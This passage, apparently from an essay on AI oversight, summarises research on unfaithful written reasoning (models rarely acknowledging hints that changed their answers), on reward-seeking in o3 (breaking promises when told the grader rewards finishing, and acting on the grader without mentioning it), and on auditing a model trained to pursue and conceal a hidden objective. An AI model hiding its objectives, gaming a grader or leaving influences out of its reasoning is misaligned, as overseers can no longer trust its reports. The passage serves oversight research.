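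Newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, but they also omit cues that influenced the answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions with added hints, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. An overseer who relied on the written reasoning would therefore have missed the hint's influence in most of these cases.

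Mayne, Kang and colleagues argue that tests with planted cues are becoming less useful because the cues now rarely influence capable models. This makes omissions harder to measure, but models may still fail to report the cues that do influence them.

### Opposite beliefs in two copies of a model

An automated grader scores a language model's answers in training, and the model may also learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards. If the grader usually rewards what the developers want, this proxy is as hard to detect as the coin-running agent's. Writing a different preference into the prompt may not expose the proxy, because the model may recognise the prompt as a test.

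Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set claimed that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty, and the other claimed the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a coding task that could be finished only by breaking a promise. They used versions of o3 saved during a training run that contained no safety training.

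| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader supposedly rewards finishing | Broke it if the grader supposedly rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, which suggests that the later version depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. Overseers could not have detected this from its ordinary behaviour.

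Written reasoning was incomplete here too. In other tests, two versions of o3 wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent. So in at least 7 per cent of transcripts, the model acted to please the grader without writing about it, and an overseer who searched the reasoning for the word "grader" would have missed these cases.

The method requires access to the model's weights, and the researchers had already decided which proxy to test.

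### Searching without being told what to look for

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find a language model's trained-in objective without being told what it was. The researchers trained the model to do whatever reward models supposedly favour, including things they favour by mistake. The model learned about these mistakes from invented documents, which claimed, for example, that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to hide the objective.

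Four teams then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and did not identify it.

The successful teams tried prompts designed to make the model reveal itself, searched the training data, and used sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's internal activity into components that people can label. The labelled components are a form of concept-based explanation, but unlike TCAV, they don't require anyone to list the concepts in advance. That requirement made TCAV unhelpful to people who hadn't been warned about a hospital tag.

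The exercise can't show how much these explanations contributed, because the teams combined them with other tools and no team had the same access without the explanations. The training data were also unusually helpful because they included documents that described the reward models' supposed mistakes in plain words. A lender's records would not include a document explaining that attending a women's college counts against an applicant.

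The teams also knew they were looking for something concerning, and none of them examined a sound model, so the exercise can't show how often they would have raised a false alarm.
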